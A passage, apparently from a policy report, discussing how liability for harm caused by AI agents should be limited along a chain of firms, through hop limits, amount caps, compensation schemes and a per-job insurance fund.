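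One compromise the group mentioned is to limit liability by distance, for example to one or two "hops" up the chain. But if liability reached only one step above the agent that did the harm, the sourcing firm could escape it by placing another company between itself and the negotiator. A cap on the amount would be safer, particularly for a small business at the top, because adding companies doesn't change the cap.

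A cap leaves some losses unpaid, and victims cannot collect under any rule if all the firms have vanished. The European Union's Directive allows member states to set up compensation schemes for such cases, preferably without public money. *Panel* (Keith, 2026) reports that a Washington panel in October discussed compulsory insurance for catastrophic AI risks, modelled on the American scheme for nuclear accidents. For everyday losses, firms that run agents could pay a small fee per job into a common fund. If one job in every thousand caused such a leak, and one in ten of those leaks left nobody to sue, the fund would need about a cent per job, plus running costs.
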